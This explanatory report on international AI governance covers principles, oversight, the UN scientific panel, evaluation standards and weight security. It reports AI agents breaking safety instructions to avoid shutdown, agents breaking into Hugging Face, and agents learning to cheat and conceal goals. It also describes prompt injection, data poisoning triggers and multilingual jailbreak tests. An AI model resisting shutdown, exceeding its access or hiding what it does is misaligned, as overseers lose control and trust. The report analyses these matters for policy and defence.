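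The team then ran all 13 documents through BERTopic, a program that groups sentences on similar subjects, and two members named each group. The team found 100 topics in the EU documents and 58 in the others, with 26 appearing in both sets. The OECD, G20 and UN texts resembled one another on many topics. The UNESCO and Council of Europe texts differed from these, partly because they focused more on vulnerable groups. The 13 documents include neither the Hiroshima code nor any summit text, so the results offer little evidence about agreement on frontier models.

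### What a count can miss

Counts help show which subjects authors feel obliged to mention and which they neglect. Someone reading one text at a time could easily overlook the neglected ones. In 2019, Jobin and colleagues were concerned that so few guidelines dealt with the energy AI consumes. Seven years later, Golpayegani and colleagues still found environmental impact underrepresented, especially in recent EU documents.

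But under Jobin and colleagues' scheme, a text can count towards a principle without requiring anyone to act. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) quotes the 2025 summit's aim of making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". That phrase would count towards four of the scheme's eleven principles: transparency, justice, preventing harm and trust. A law requiring developers to publish their test results within 30 days would count towards only one or two.

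Broad categories also make different recommendations look alike. Jobin and colleagues put safety, security, precaution and bodily integrity under one principle, preventing harm. A guideline on guarding model weights and a guideline on checking surgical robots would both fall under it, even though a company could follow either one and ignore the other.

Counts can also make agreement look more independent than it is. Golpayegani and colleagues hand-coded both the OECD Recommendation and the G20 statement of 2019, but the G20 drew its principles from the OECD's. More governments have accepted a concept that appears in both, but they did not arrive at it separately.

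Principles that often appear together may still conflict. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* reports a correlation of 0.85 between privacy and fairness. But Jobin and colleagues point out that developers may need larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, while privacy requires giving people more control over their data. To check whether its lending model disadvantages an ethnic minority, a bank may have to ask customers about their ethnicity, which some would rather not reveal. Two guidelines that both list privacy and fairness could give the bank opposite advice.

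A falling count of a term can also mislead. Golpayegani and colleagues found accountability less prominent in later EU documents, where the language of compliance and enforcement had replaced it. Anyone who counted only "accountability" might conclude that the EU had lost interest in holding companies responsible, when it was writing binding duties for them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) similarly notes that in AI policy the same term can stand for voluntary guidance in one place and a binding duty in another.

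### Human oversight

Golpayegani and colleagues describe this problem as "same terminology, different values". Sometimes even the required acts differ. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent run its pumps. What human oversight would involve depends on whose text the company follows:

- The OECD treats oversight as a safeguard that AI actors should put in place, including against misuse. The company would give its engineers a way to monitor the agent and intervene.
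- UNESCO wants a human to have the final say where a decision is hard to reverse. An engineer would have to approve any release of untreated sewage into a river.
- The Council of Europe's explanatory report mentions human review as a safeguard for people whose rights a system significantly affects. A household that the agent had cut off could ask a person to reconsider.
- The leaders in the Call for Control want AI to remain "under human direction, oversight and control", in the text from the President of the Republic of Finland. This could include all of the above, but they do not specify any of it.
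- The Paris signatories use "oversight" for national authorities that supervise developers and for independent scrutiny of a developer's governance. Neither involves anyone watching the pumps.

None of these can replace the others. The engineers might have a good override button but never press it, because 400 pumps produce more alerts than three people can read. The company could then truthfully claim to have human oversight even though the household had nobody to call.

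### Transparency

The OECD alone asks for four kinds of information under this heading: what a system can and cannot do, whether someone is dealing with AI, the data and reasoning behind an output (where feasible and useful), and what a person needs to challenge a harmful output.

The texts on frontier models mainly cover the first kind. In Seoul, though, companies promised to publish how they manage risk, which is information about the company more than about any particular model. The Call for Control also counts shared reports of serious incidents as transparency, even though they might reach only other governments.

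These kinds of information are useful to different people. Someone whose loan application a bank has rejected needs an explanation of the decision, not an 80-page report on whether the underlying model can help design a pathogen. An official responsible for biosecurity does need that report.

Jobin and colleagues found even more variety in 2019. Some guidelines called for developers to disclose source code, while others wanted to know how data was used, who was responsible for a system or how much had been invested in it. The proposed methods also varied by author. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from companies. This is unsurprising, since audits, unlike most technical solutions, give outsiders access.

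### Where the agreement is real

Agreement on a recommendation is substantive if two people with the same evidence could usually tell whether a developer had followed it. The OECD, the G7 and the Paris signatories all ask developers, in similar words, to disclose a model's capabilities and limitations, and this recommendation meets the test. One good public report on each model would largely satisfy all three. Anyone can check whether the report exists, but checking its accuracy is harder.

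The G7, the Seoul companies and the Call for Control also all recommend testing before release, without conditions. A developer that released a frontier model without checking it for dangerous abilities would clearly fall short of all three texts. The G7 and the Paris signatories both name cyberattacks and CBRN weapons as risks to test for, but they don't agree on what result should prevent a release.

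The recommendations also agree on risk management, but this agreement is more limited. The OECD and the Council of Europe both call for repeated risk assessments and for records that an inspector could check. But a company can keep complete records and still take risks that most people would consider unacceptable.

The G7 and the Seoul companies agree that developers should protect model weights. Neither of the 2026 texts includes this recommendation, which is a serious omission. A thief who copied a model would not have to test it, report incidents or install a shutdown mechanism, so a single theft could undo most of what those texts are meant to achieve.

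The recommendations agree less on stopping a model than the frequent talk of control suggests. The Seoul commitments give a reason to stop but no mechanism for shutting down a model that is already running. The Paris Call includes such a mechanism but no rule on when to use it. Only the five companies that signed both texts have promised both a reason to stop and a way to do it, at least on paper.

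The recommendations share the word "accountability" but mostly differ in what they mean by it. For the OECD it includes keeping records, for the companies that made the Seoul commitments it means assigning responsibilities internally, and the Council of Europe wants someone to answer for harm to human rights. A developer could therefore call itself accountable because it had appointed a head of safety, even if people harmed by its model had nobody to sue. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines rarely defined responsibility, and that the parties they named as responsible ranged from individual designers to the whole industry.

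Shared words still have some use. A government that has endorsed human oversight will find it awkward to argue that nobody should supervise AI, and diplomats can start from the phrase to negotiate something more precise. Golpayegani and colleagues recommend shared, machine-readable vocabularies in which organisations define their terms. A regulator could then see that "oversight" means an override button in one text and a government inspector in another, but governments would still have to decide whether to require the button, the inspector or both.

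## Which risks come first and how much evidence is enough

Even if governments agreed on what every term means, they could still disagree about where to spend their limited money and staff. Some worry most about people using AI for cyberattacks or CBRN weapons. Others worry more about losing control of AI agents, violations of people's rights, or some countries gaining almost nothing from AI. Governments also disagree about when to act, because there is little evidence for some of these dangers and there may not be much more until one of them happens.

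### Four priorities

Few of the texts rank these harms openly, but their firmest requests make the signatories' priorities fairly clear. The table compares those priorities with the findings of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The panel's preliminary report, published in July, touches on all four harms, and a shorter brief, published in September, covers loss of control.

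| Harm | Who stresses it most | What the panel found | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for cyber or CBRN attacks | Paris Call, White House accord | Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks | How far AI helps people make biological weapons |
| Loss of control | International Dialogues on AI Safety, Call for Control | In laboratories, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown | How likely a severe case is, and when it might come |
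| Violations of rights | Council of Europe, UNESCO | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes | How harms to individuals add up across a society |
| Exclusion from AI's benefits | China, BRICS, governments in the Geneva consultations | Over 1,000 languages have the foundations for use in AI but remain unserved | Whether gains on single tasks will raise the output of whole economies |

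The evidence is strongest for harms that already happen often, because they leave victims, court cases and statistics. It is weakest for some of the harms that could be most severe. A government that ranks risks by evidence will therefore start with rights violations and exclusion, while one that ranks them by possible damage will start with weapons and loss of control.

Cyberattacks rank high either way. The panel reports that an advanced model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox's developers used such models to look for weaknesses and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. An attacker with the same model could have exploited those flaws first. The panel also found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed for biological weapons, but it could not say by how much or under what conditions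 someone could cause a pandemic.

### How the UN panel reached its findings

The panel's members serve in their personal capacity. They review existing research on non-military AI and record where scientists agree and disagree. The July report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. Not requiring full endorsement helped the panel publish within four months of its first meeting, but readers cannot tell which findings individual members doubt.

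The panel's main finding is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. It found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also found benefits, many of them from systems built for a single task. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and because clinics were ready to treat those who had it, the screening saved thousands from blindness.

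The evidence on jobs is mixed. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but the results might also differ because the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, whose losses a study of a wider group could miss.

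The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found little evidence on how well they work in practice. Anyone who wants governments to act early therefore has to deal with uncertainty about the remedies as well as the risks.

### Three conditions for losing control

The panel's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examines the case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the research organisation METR, and wider research. It defines loss of control to include cases where people can steer or stop a system only some of the time.

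In the press release, the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that researchers have long warned could lead to it:

1. **A misaligned goal.** The system pursues an aim that conflicts with what people intended.
2. **The capability to pursue it.** The system has the skills it needs, such as finding a way through a network's defences.
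3. **An environment that allows it.** Weak security or poor monitoring gives the system room to act.

Bengio said that all three had now come together in a real system. If loss of control requires all three, removing any one should prevent it. Developers can try to train out bad goals, limit a system's abilities or seal off its environment. The panel's immediate lesson was about the environment, because basic security had failed. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Better security will help against such an agent only until the agent is skilled enough to get past it.

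Making an agent more competent does not correct a misaligned goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's distinction between a system that makes mistakes and one that works consistently towards the wrong goal. A bookkeeping agent that misreads invoices will make fewer errors as it improves, but if it has learned to hide losses because its training rewarded tidy accounts, the losses will become harder to find.

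One incident can show that something is possible, but it can't show how often to expect it. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* notes that some of the agents' tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, so these agents may have had an unusually strong incentive to cheat. But employers also set impossible tasks, usually without realising it. The panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it did not take that uncertainty as evidence that people will keep control.

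### The International AI Safety Report

After the Bletchley summit, governments backed a separate scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Its second edition, published in early 2026, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by how they arise:

- **Malicious use** covers people who set out to do harm, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
- **Malfunctions** range from unreliable answers to loss of control.
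- **Systemic risks** come from the widespread use of AI, even if each system works as intended. Effects on jobs are an example.

These categories are useful because they point to different remedies. Better engineering can fix a malfunction, but it will not help a translator whose customers have switched to a program that works as intended. The categories do not settle which risk should come first, and some of the priorities in the table fall under more than one of them. A violation of people's rights, for example, can be a malfunction, as when a hiring program wrongly rejects women, or misuse, as when a government uses accurate face recognition to find its critics.

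Bengio acknowledged deep uncertainty when he discussed the new edition in February, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). He was firmer about the safeguards, calling the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective safeguards in place "a critical challenge" in Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*.

The two scientific bodies are not fully independent. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its claims. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

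### The evidence dilemma

One idea the two bodies share is the **evidence dilemma**. Governments that act early may lock in rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, it may come too late to prevent the harm.

Proving a risk takes time, partly because the technology changes during the research. On CyberGym, a test in which agents must reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year, according to the panel. A year-long study over that period would have described systems far less capable than those in use when it was published. Developers also hold much of the evidence. Government experts mainly see the test data that companies choose to share, and waiting alone will not give them more access.

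Politicians have drawn different lessons from this ignorance. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), UN Secretary-General Guterres said at the launch of the July report that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand", and urged leaders to use the panel's evidence and act without delay. Michael Kratsios, whose government rejects international control of AI, told the Security Council almost the same thing in September: "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." The IPS Journal commentary that quotes him proposes giving an international body enough expertise and money to understand the technology.

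#### A worked example

Whether to wait for more evidence depends on how much harm a false alarm or a delay would do, and whether anyone could undo that harm.

A government is considering a precaution that would have a one-time cost of €2 billion, mostly through delayed products. There is a 10% chance that the danger it guards against is real. If it is, it would do €10 billion of damage a year for ten years, and the precaution would prevent all of that damage. After one year, the government will know for certain whether the danger is real.

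If the government waits a year and the danger proves real, the damage depends on whether the harm is reversible. If it is, the damage will be €10 billion, and the government can then pay for the precaution. If it isn't, perhaps because a developer has already published a model's weights, the precaution will no longer work and the damage will reach €100 billion.

| Choice | Cost if the danger is real (10%) | Cost if it is a false alarm (90%) | Expected cost |
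|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | €2 billion | €2 billion | €2 billion |
| Wait, when the harm is reversible | €12 billion | Nothing | €1.2 billion |
| Wait, when the harm is irreversible | €100 billion | Nothing | €10 billion |

Waiting costs less than acting if the government can stop the harm later, but five times as much if it can't, even with the same probability and yearly damage. Acting early is worthwhile above a probability of 2% for the irreversible harm, but only above about 17% for the reversible one. Two experts who put the probability at 3% and 15% could therefore disagree about the science and still both advise the government to act early on the irreversible harm and wait on the reversible one.

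#### What the example leaves out

Rules can be hard to reverse too. If the precaution cost €2 billion every year for ten years and nobody could repeal it, acting would cost €20 billion, and waiting would be better even if the harm were irreversible. This is a good reason to give early rules an expiry date.

A precaution may also fail. If it prevented only half the irreversible damage, acting would cost an expected €7 billion, still less than waiting. If it prevented only a tenth, acting would cost an expected €11 billion, slightly more than waiting. The panel's lack of evidence on governance instruments therefore weakens the case for expensive early measures.

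False alarms can also do irreversible harm. If a badly written rule had held back the eye screening in India, some patients would have gone blind. A government can reduce this risk by restricting only the most capable general-purpose models and letting medical regulators oversee systems that just read eye scans.

Anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. If the possible damage were €10 trillion, a probability of 0.02% would justify spending €2 billion. A claim about extreme harm therefore needs a believable account of how it would happen, with evidence for each step. The panel's three conditions outline such an account for loss of control. A claim that the harm is irreversible needs evidence too. Irreversibility is clear for published weights, but less clear for an agent that people have so far managed to stop.

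Governments have options between a ban and doing nothing. Compulsory tests and incident reports are among the easiest early measures to defend, because a government can repeal them and they produce some of the evidence it is waiting for.

### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

The IPS Journal commentary, by a former OECD chief of staff, objects to how much attention extreme risks receive. When the Security Council met in September to discuss existential risks from AI, the outside speakers included technology executives and Bengio, but no women or civil society groups. The briefing left out the social, economic and labour effects, although they "can be just as serious as losing control over AI agents". The commentary argues that looking for ways to fix the technology also distracts governments from the concentration of wealth and power behind it.

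The Council's agenda is weak evidence of a general pattern, because its mandate is peace and security, as the commentary acknowledges. The evidence from the UN panel's work is mixed. Most of the seven subject areas in its July report concern matters such as health, the economy, rights and children. But its first single-subject brief was about loss of control, while briefs on child safety and the environment are still only planned.

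The best reply to the critics is that the same tests and reports can serve both purposes. For example, models have weaker safeguards in some languages. The panel cites a machine translation into Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A government that hired Tigrinya speakers to check whether a model refuses to help with weapons could also ask them to check its medical translations. A channel for engineers to report escaped agents could also take reports of chatbots that encourage suicide.

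Some extreme and everyday harms may also have a common cause. The panel groups bias, deception, sycophancy and loss of control together as alignment risks. It links sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them, to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Chatbots become sycophantic because people prefer answers that agree with them. Agents can similarly learn to cheat if training rewards a high score regardless of how they get it. Training methods that rewarded what people actually need could reduce both problems.

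The reply is much weaker on labour and inequality. No test before release can show how a model will affect wages in a given place, because that depends on employers, unions and taxes. Discrimination may also appear only once an organisation uses a system in a particular setting, which is why HUDERIA starts with the context. Even where the same institution could deal with both kinds of harm, its staff have limited time, so a testing institute that assigns all its experts to biological weapons has nobody left to examine hiring software.

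### Doubts about the panel's independence

Governments are more likely to accept unwelcome evidence from a panel they consider independent. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* raises several doubts about the UN's panel. Its author, Tony Oweke, used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to have more say over the panel than rich countries would accept.

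Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The resolution that created the panel also did not specify how the panel should decide its rules of procedure. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a plenary of all member states sets the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Governments there also approve the summaries, which lets them weaken the wording but makes it harder for them to disown the result.

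The AI panel's speed is another concern. The climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, which leaves time for extensive review. An assessment of AI agents that took seven years would be useless by the time it appeared, but the AI panel's annual schedule leaves less time for checking, and its thematic briefs receive less scrutiny than its annual reports. The July report shows signs of haste. In its summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while in the main text the figure is roughly 60% of American employment and the starting year is 1940. This slip is harmless, but a similar one in an estimate of biological risk might not be.

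The UN's role also raises questions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, member states did not want to put the UN's digital technology office in charge of supporting the panel. Yet that office and its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, now coordinate the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. Gill is also promoting the UN's proposed risk framework. The panel says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings.

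Bengio campaigns for stricter oversight. He signed the scientists' letter of October 2026, and LawZero, where he is scientific director, signed the Paris Call. The panel published its brief on the day Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control. This makes it more important for the panel to keep evidence and advice apart, although it doesn't make the findings wrong, and the members from industry may lean the other way. The panel has not always kept the two apart. It describes its work as non-prescriptive, but wrote in July that agentic AI "demands action". Guterres went further at the launch and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel could answer some of these doubts by publishing members' financial interests and recording where they disagree.

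### What evidence would change minds

Part of the dispute over loss of control is about what to call undisputed events. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. John Thickstun of Cornell University told Anadolu, in *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, that AI had not become too capable for people to control. Both can be right if Russell means agents that evade control for a few days and Thickstun means systems that nobody can ever bring back under control.

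Thickstun also suspects companies of exaggerating their models' abilities to attract investment and influence regulation, so more announcements from OpenAI are unlikely to persuade him. Findings from organisations that don't sell models should count for more, and Britain's AI Security Institute has already reported autonomy and deception of a kind it had not seen before. The sceptics' position would be hardest to defend if an agent in ordinary use, with competent security in place, kept pursuing a harmful goal after its operators had repeatedly tried to stop it.

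People who fear loss of control would have reason to worry less if independent testers searched several generations of increasingly capable agents and found no hidden goals. The testers would first have to show that their methods work, for example by finding goals that other researchers had planted. A long period without incidents would also be reassuring, but only if developers were required to report them. On biological weapons, the most useful evidence would come from trials that compare novices who use a frontier model with novices who don't. If the model made no difference in repeated trials, the case for restricting it on those grounds would be much weaker.

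The case for giving jobs higher priority would be stronger if young workers in several countries with different labour laws suffered losses like those in the United States. Critics also argue that work on extreme risks crowds out work on discrimination. To test this, regulators and testing institutes could publish how many staff work on each. If the number working on discrimination fell whenever the number working on extreme risks rose, the critics would have a strong case.

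## Who sets the standards and what they measure

Much of the evidence that could change minds would come from tests, and two testers can't compare results unless they use the same method. This is one reason nearly every text calls for common standards. The Paris signatories, for example, want common technical standards for evaluating frontier models.

The word "standard" can mean rules for running a company, advice on keeping attackers out, or methods for finding out what a model can do. A developer could do well on one of these and badly on the others.

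### Certifying the company

ISO/IEC 42001 is the same kind of standard as the one behind the quality management certificates that many factories display. A company first decides which of its AI activities the certificate will cover. It then assigns responsibilities, sets objectives and assesses its risks. An annex lists 38 controls, covering areas such as data quality, event logs and suppliers, and the company must apply each one or explain why it doesn't need to. It must also audit itself regularly and correct any problems it finds.

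ISO and IEC write the standard but don't certify anyone. The company hires a certification body, whose auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and check a sample of records. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors normally return every year. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the auditors' competence and impartiality.

Two companion standards, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005, offer guidance. The first adapts general risk management to AI and mainly covers risks to an organisation's objectives. The second covers assessing a system's effects on individuals and society. A company needs both, because a hiring program could quietly reject older applicants for years without harming the company's objectives.

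Suppose a developer's procedure requires a committee to see the results of a biological misuse test before each release. The auditor picks ten releases and finds minutes for each with the results attached. The developer passes, even if the committee approved a model with alarming results, because the procedure only required the committee to look at them. The certificate may also cover only part of the company. A developer could certify its customer service chatbot and leave out the laboratory that trains its frontier models, so a buyer should check the certificate's scope before relying on it.

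The standard still has some value for safety. It applies to a hospital as well as to a frontier developer, it doesn't become outdated with each new model, and it produces records that a regulator could later examine.

### Keeping attackers out

The main international security guidance came out in November 2023, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidelines for secure AI development. Agencies from 16 other countries endorsed them. They follow a system through four stages:

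- **Design.** Staff work out who might attack the system and how, and weigh security when they choose a model.
- **Development.** They check where data, software and models come from, keep track of them and document them.
- **Deployment.** They protect the infrastructure and the model, prepare for incidents, and release the system only after testing its security.
- **Operation.** They monitor what goes into the system and how it behaves, update it safely and share what they learn.

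Much of this is ordinary computer security. The less familiar part is attacks that work only on AI. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. An attacker might also poison training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase.

Both attacks matter more when the model is an agent, because it can act on what it reads. In 2026 the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint advice on adopting AI agents. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks, giving an agent no more access than it needs, and keeping people in charge of important actions. For example, an agent that books business trips needs a calendar and a payment card with a low limit. If it can also read the whole company's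 email, one malicious message could make it send that email to an attacker.

ETSI, a European standards organisation whose members are mostly companies, has put similar advice into a form that is easier to check. Its baseline security requirements for AI began as a technical specification in 2025 and have since become a European Standard. They consist of 13 principles, each with detailed provisions that assign duties to developers, system operators or those who control the data. ETSI also adds a fifth stage, the end of a system's life, when someone has to dispose of the data and the model securely, because a thief could still use model weights left on a discarded drive.

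#### How strong the protection should be

A requirement to "protect the model" means little unless it specifies the thief. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, addressed this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building, and proposed five security levels, each based on the attacker it should stop:

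1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. routine operations by the most capable states;
5. those states' top-priority operations.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends keeping copies of the weights on a few tightly controlled systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hiring outsiders to try to steal the weights. In the report's view, developers could not reach the fifth of its five security levels without government help.

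Some protections are simple, such as capping how fast the computers holding a model's weights can send data out. An intruder with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy a two-terabyte model in under four and a half hours. At ten megabits per second, the copying would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing. A cap works only if the intruder can't get the weights out another way, such as through an employee with a portable drive.

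RAND's levels would be a useful addition to the Hiroshima code, which includes guarding model weights but does not specify how well. Two developers can both report "strong security" when one means level 2 and the other means level 4. But the levels are hard to verify, because even though a successful break-in proves that a developer has fallen short, a failed one may only mean that the testers were less skilled than a foreign intelligence service.

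### Measuring the model

The Paris signatories mostly had the third kind of standard in mind. They named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science as a body that could make results more comparable. Its members are government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator.

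Members have published three joint tests, mainly to find out how to test. The models' scores were a secondary concern.

#### The same model with different scores

In the autumn of 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore scored it at 89.9% on a set of school maths problems and the United States at 96.4%, although both had given it the same eight worked examples. The teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted answers from the model's text and in how much they let it write while reasoning. After they removed these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

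On a reading test with some unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions and scored the model at 73.3 and 77.5 out of 100, respectively. The American team refined its instructions, had the model reason step by step, and scored it at 82.7. A determined attacker would also refine the instructions, so the American score is the better guide to what someone could get out of the model. The other two may be closer to an ordinary user's experience.

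#### Ten languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards still work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model evaluated the answers, and people who knew the languages then checked them.

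Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. The figures come from a single run in each language, and few people checked the answers in most languages, so small differences between languages mean little.

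#### Agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless requests that contained a prompt injection or were vague enough for the agent to make a mistake, such as an instruction to email someone when two contacts had the same name. The tools were simulated.

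Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. An agent could fail a task by doing something harmful, but also by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by being unable to work the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed in execution. A low score could therefore come from a clumsy agent that needs more training or a dangerous one that needs less access.

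The automated judges were another weak point. They disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task, an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as innocent. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation. One of them helped make a fake identity while advising its user to use such simulations responsibly.

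Britain led the cybersecurity part, in which three members ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises and varied the settings. The choice of exercises affected the results most. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. More randomness in the output worsened only one model's performance. That model also used up its text allowance in about 81% of its failures on the harder set of exercises, but doubling the allowance hardly helped. A common method may need to fix only a few settings to make results comparable, though newer models may be sensitive to different ones.

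#### What the guidance leaves out

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of these lessons into its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document advises testers to define what they want to measure before they start, score all models by the same criteria and check automated judgments against human ones. Testers need not always give every model the same instructions, because an instruction that suits one model may hide what another can do.

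The guidance covers tests in which a computer grades the answers, as in a multiple-choice exam. The Network left out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and trials of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. These are the tests a government would most need to judge the risk of loss of control or help with a biological weapon, so the Paris signatories' common framework still lacks a common method for the risks they named. The Network also left out how to interpret test results. Its members plan to work on agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

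Some of the gaps are scientific. UK AISI's earlier summary, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, lists eight points on which members agreed, such as reporting uncertainty and testing in several languages. Members had not settled how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it, or how much to publish about a test that reveals a dangerous ability. Canada's institute has since argued for openness about methods but secrecy about hazardous data and ways around safeguards. Outside the Network, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test.

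The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, of May 2025, treats measurement as one of the field's unsolved problems. The conference that produced it had over 100 participants from academia, industry and government, according to Singapore AISI's *International Joint Testing Exercise*. The participants sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling systems after deployment. The first area includes more precise and repeatable ways to measure dangerous abilities. The participants argued that rivals could share some of this work because better safety measurements would benefit them all. The document is a research agenda, so it sets no requirements for developers.

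### Why ten runs may not be enough

UK AISI reported that one version of a model completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 runs, and that a later version did so in 6 of 10. If a rule required extra safeguards once a model succeeded more than 50% of the time, these results would not be enough to show that the later version had crossed the threshold and the earlier one had not, because ten runs are too few to estimate either success rate precisely.

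But ten runs are a small sample. A fair coin lands heads six or more times in ten tosses about 38% of the time. A Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For an observed rate *p* in *n* runs, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 3 successes in 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is about 31% to 83%. Both intervals contain 50%, so neither result shows whether a version crossed the threshold. The runs also don't firmly establish that the later version is better, because if the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in roughly 37% of such comparisons, by Fisher's exact test.

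The verdict therefore depends on how the rule treats uncertainty:

| The model has crossed the threshold if... | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| the observed rate is above 50% | No | Yes |
| the whole interval is above 50% | No | No |
| any part of the interval is above 50% | Yes | Yes |

The second rule gives a developer a reason to test as little as possible, because a small sample almost never proves anything, while the third gives it a reason to test more. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to 22–40%, and the earlier version would not have crossed the threshold under any of the three rules. With 60 successes in 100 runs, the interval would run from just over 50% to 69%, and the later version would have crossed the threshold under all three.

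A hundred runs cost about ten times as much as ten, and a long simulated attack can be expensive. UK AISI has released a tool that saves money by stopping tests once their results are precise enough. Seah and colleagues found that going from five to ten attempts hardly reduced the uncertainty in their hacking tests, but they averaged over dozens of exercises, so someone who cares about one particular attack can't rely on that finding.

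The threshold may also be the wrong one, because an attacker who can try ten times needs to succeed only once. If the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, a success rate of 6.7% per run gives an even chance of at least one success in ten. The intervals for both versions lie entirely above that rate. So although the 20 runs can't settle whether a model usually succeeds, they are good evidence that an attacker with ten attempts probably would, at least on a network like the simulated one.

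More runs don't help if the test is unrealistic or the testers have set it up badly. In the Network's first exercise, a difference in software changed a score by more than six points. An error of that size could put a model with a true rate near 50% on either side of the limit.

### Who would set the threshold

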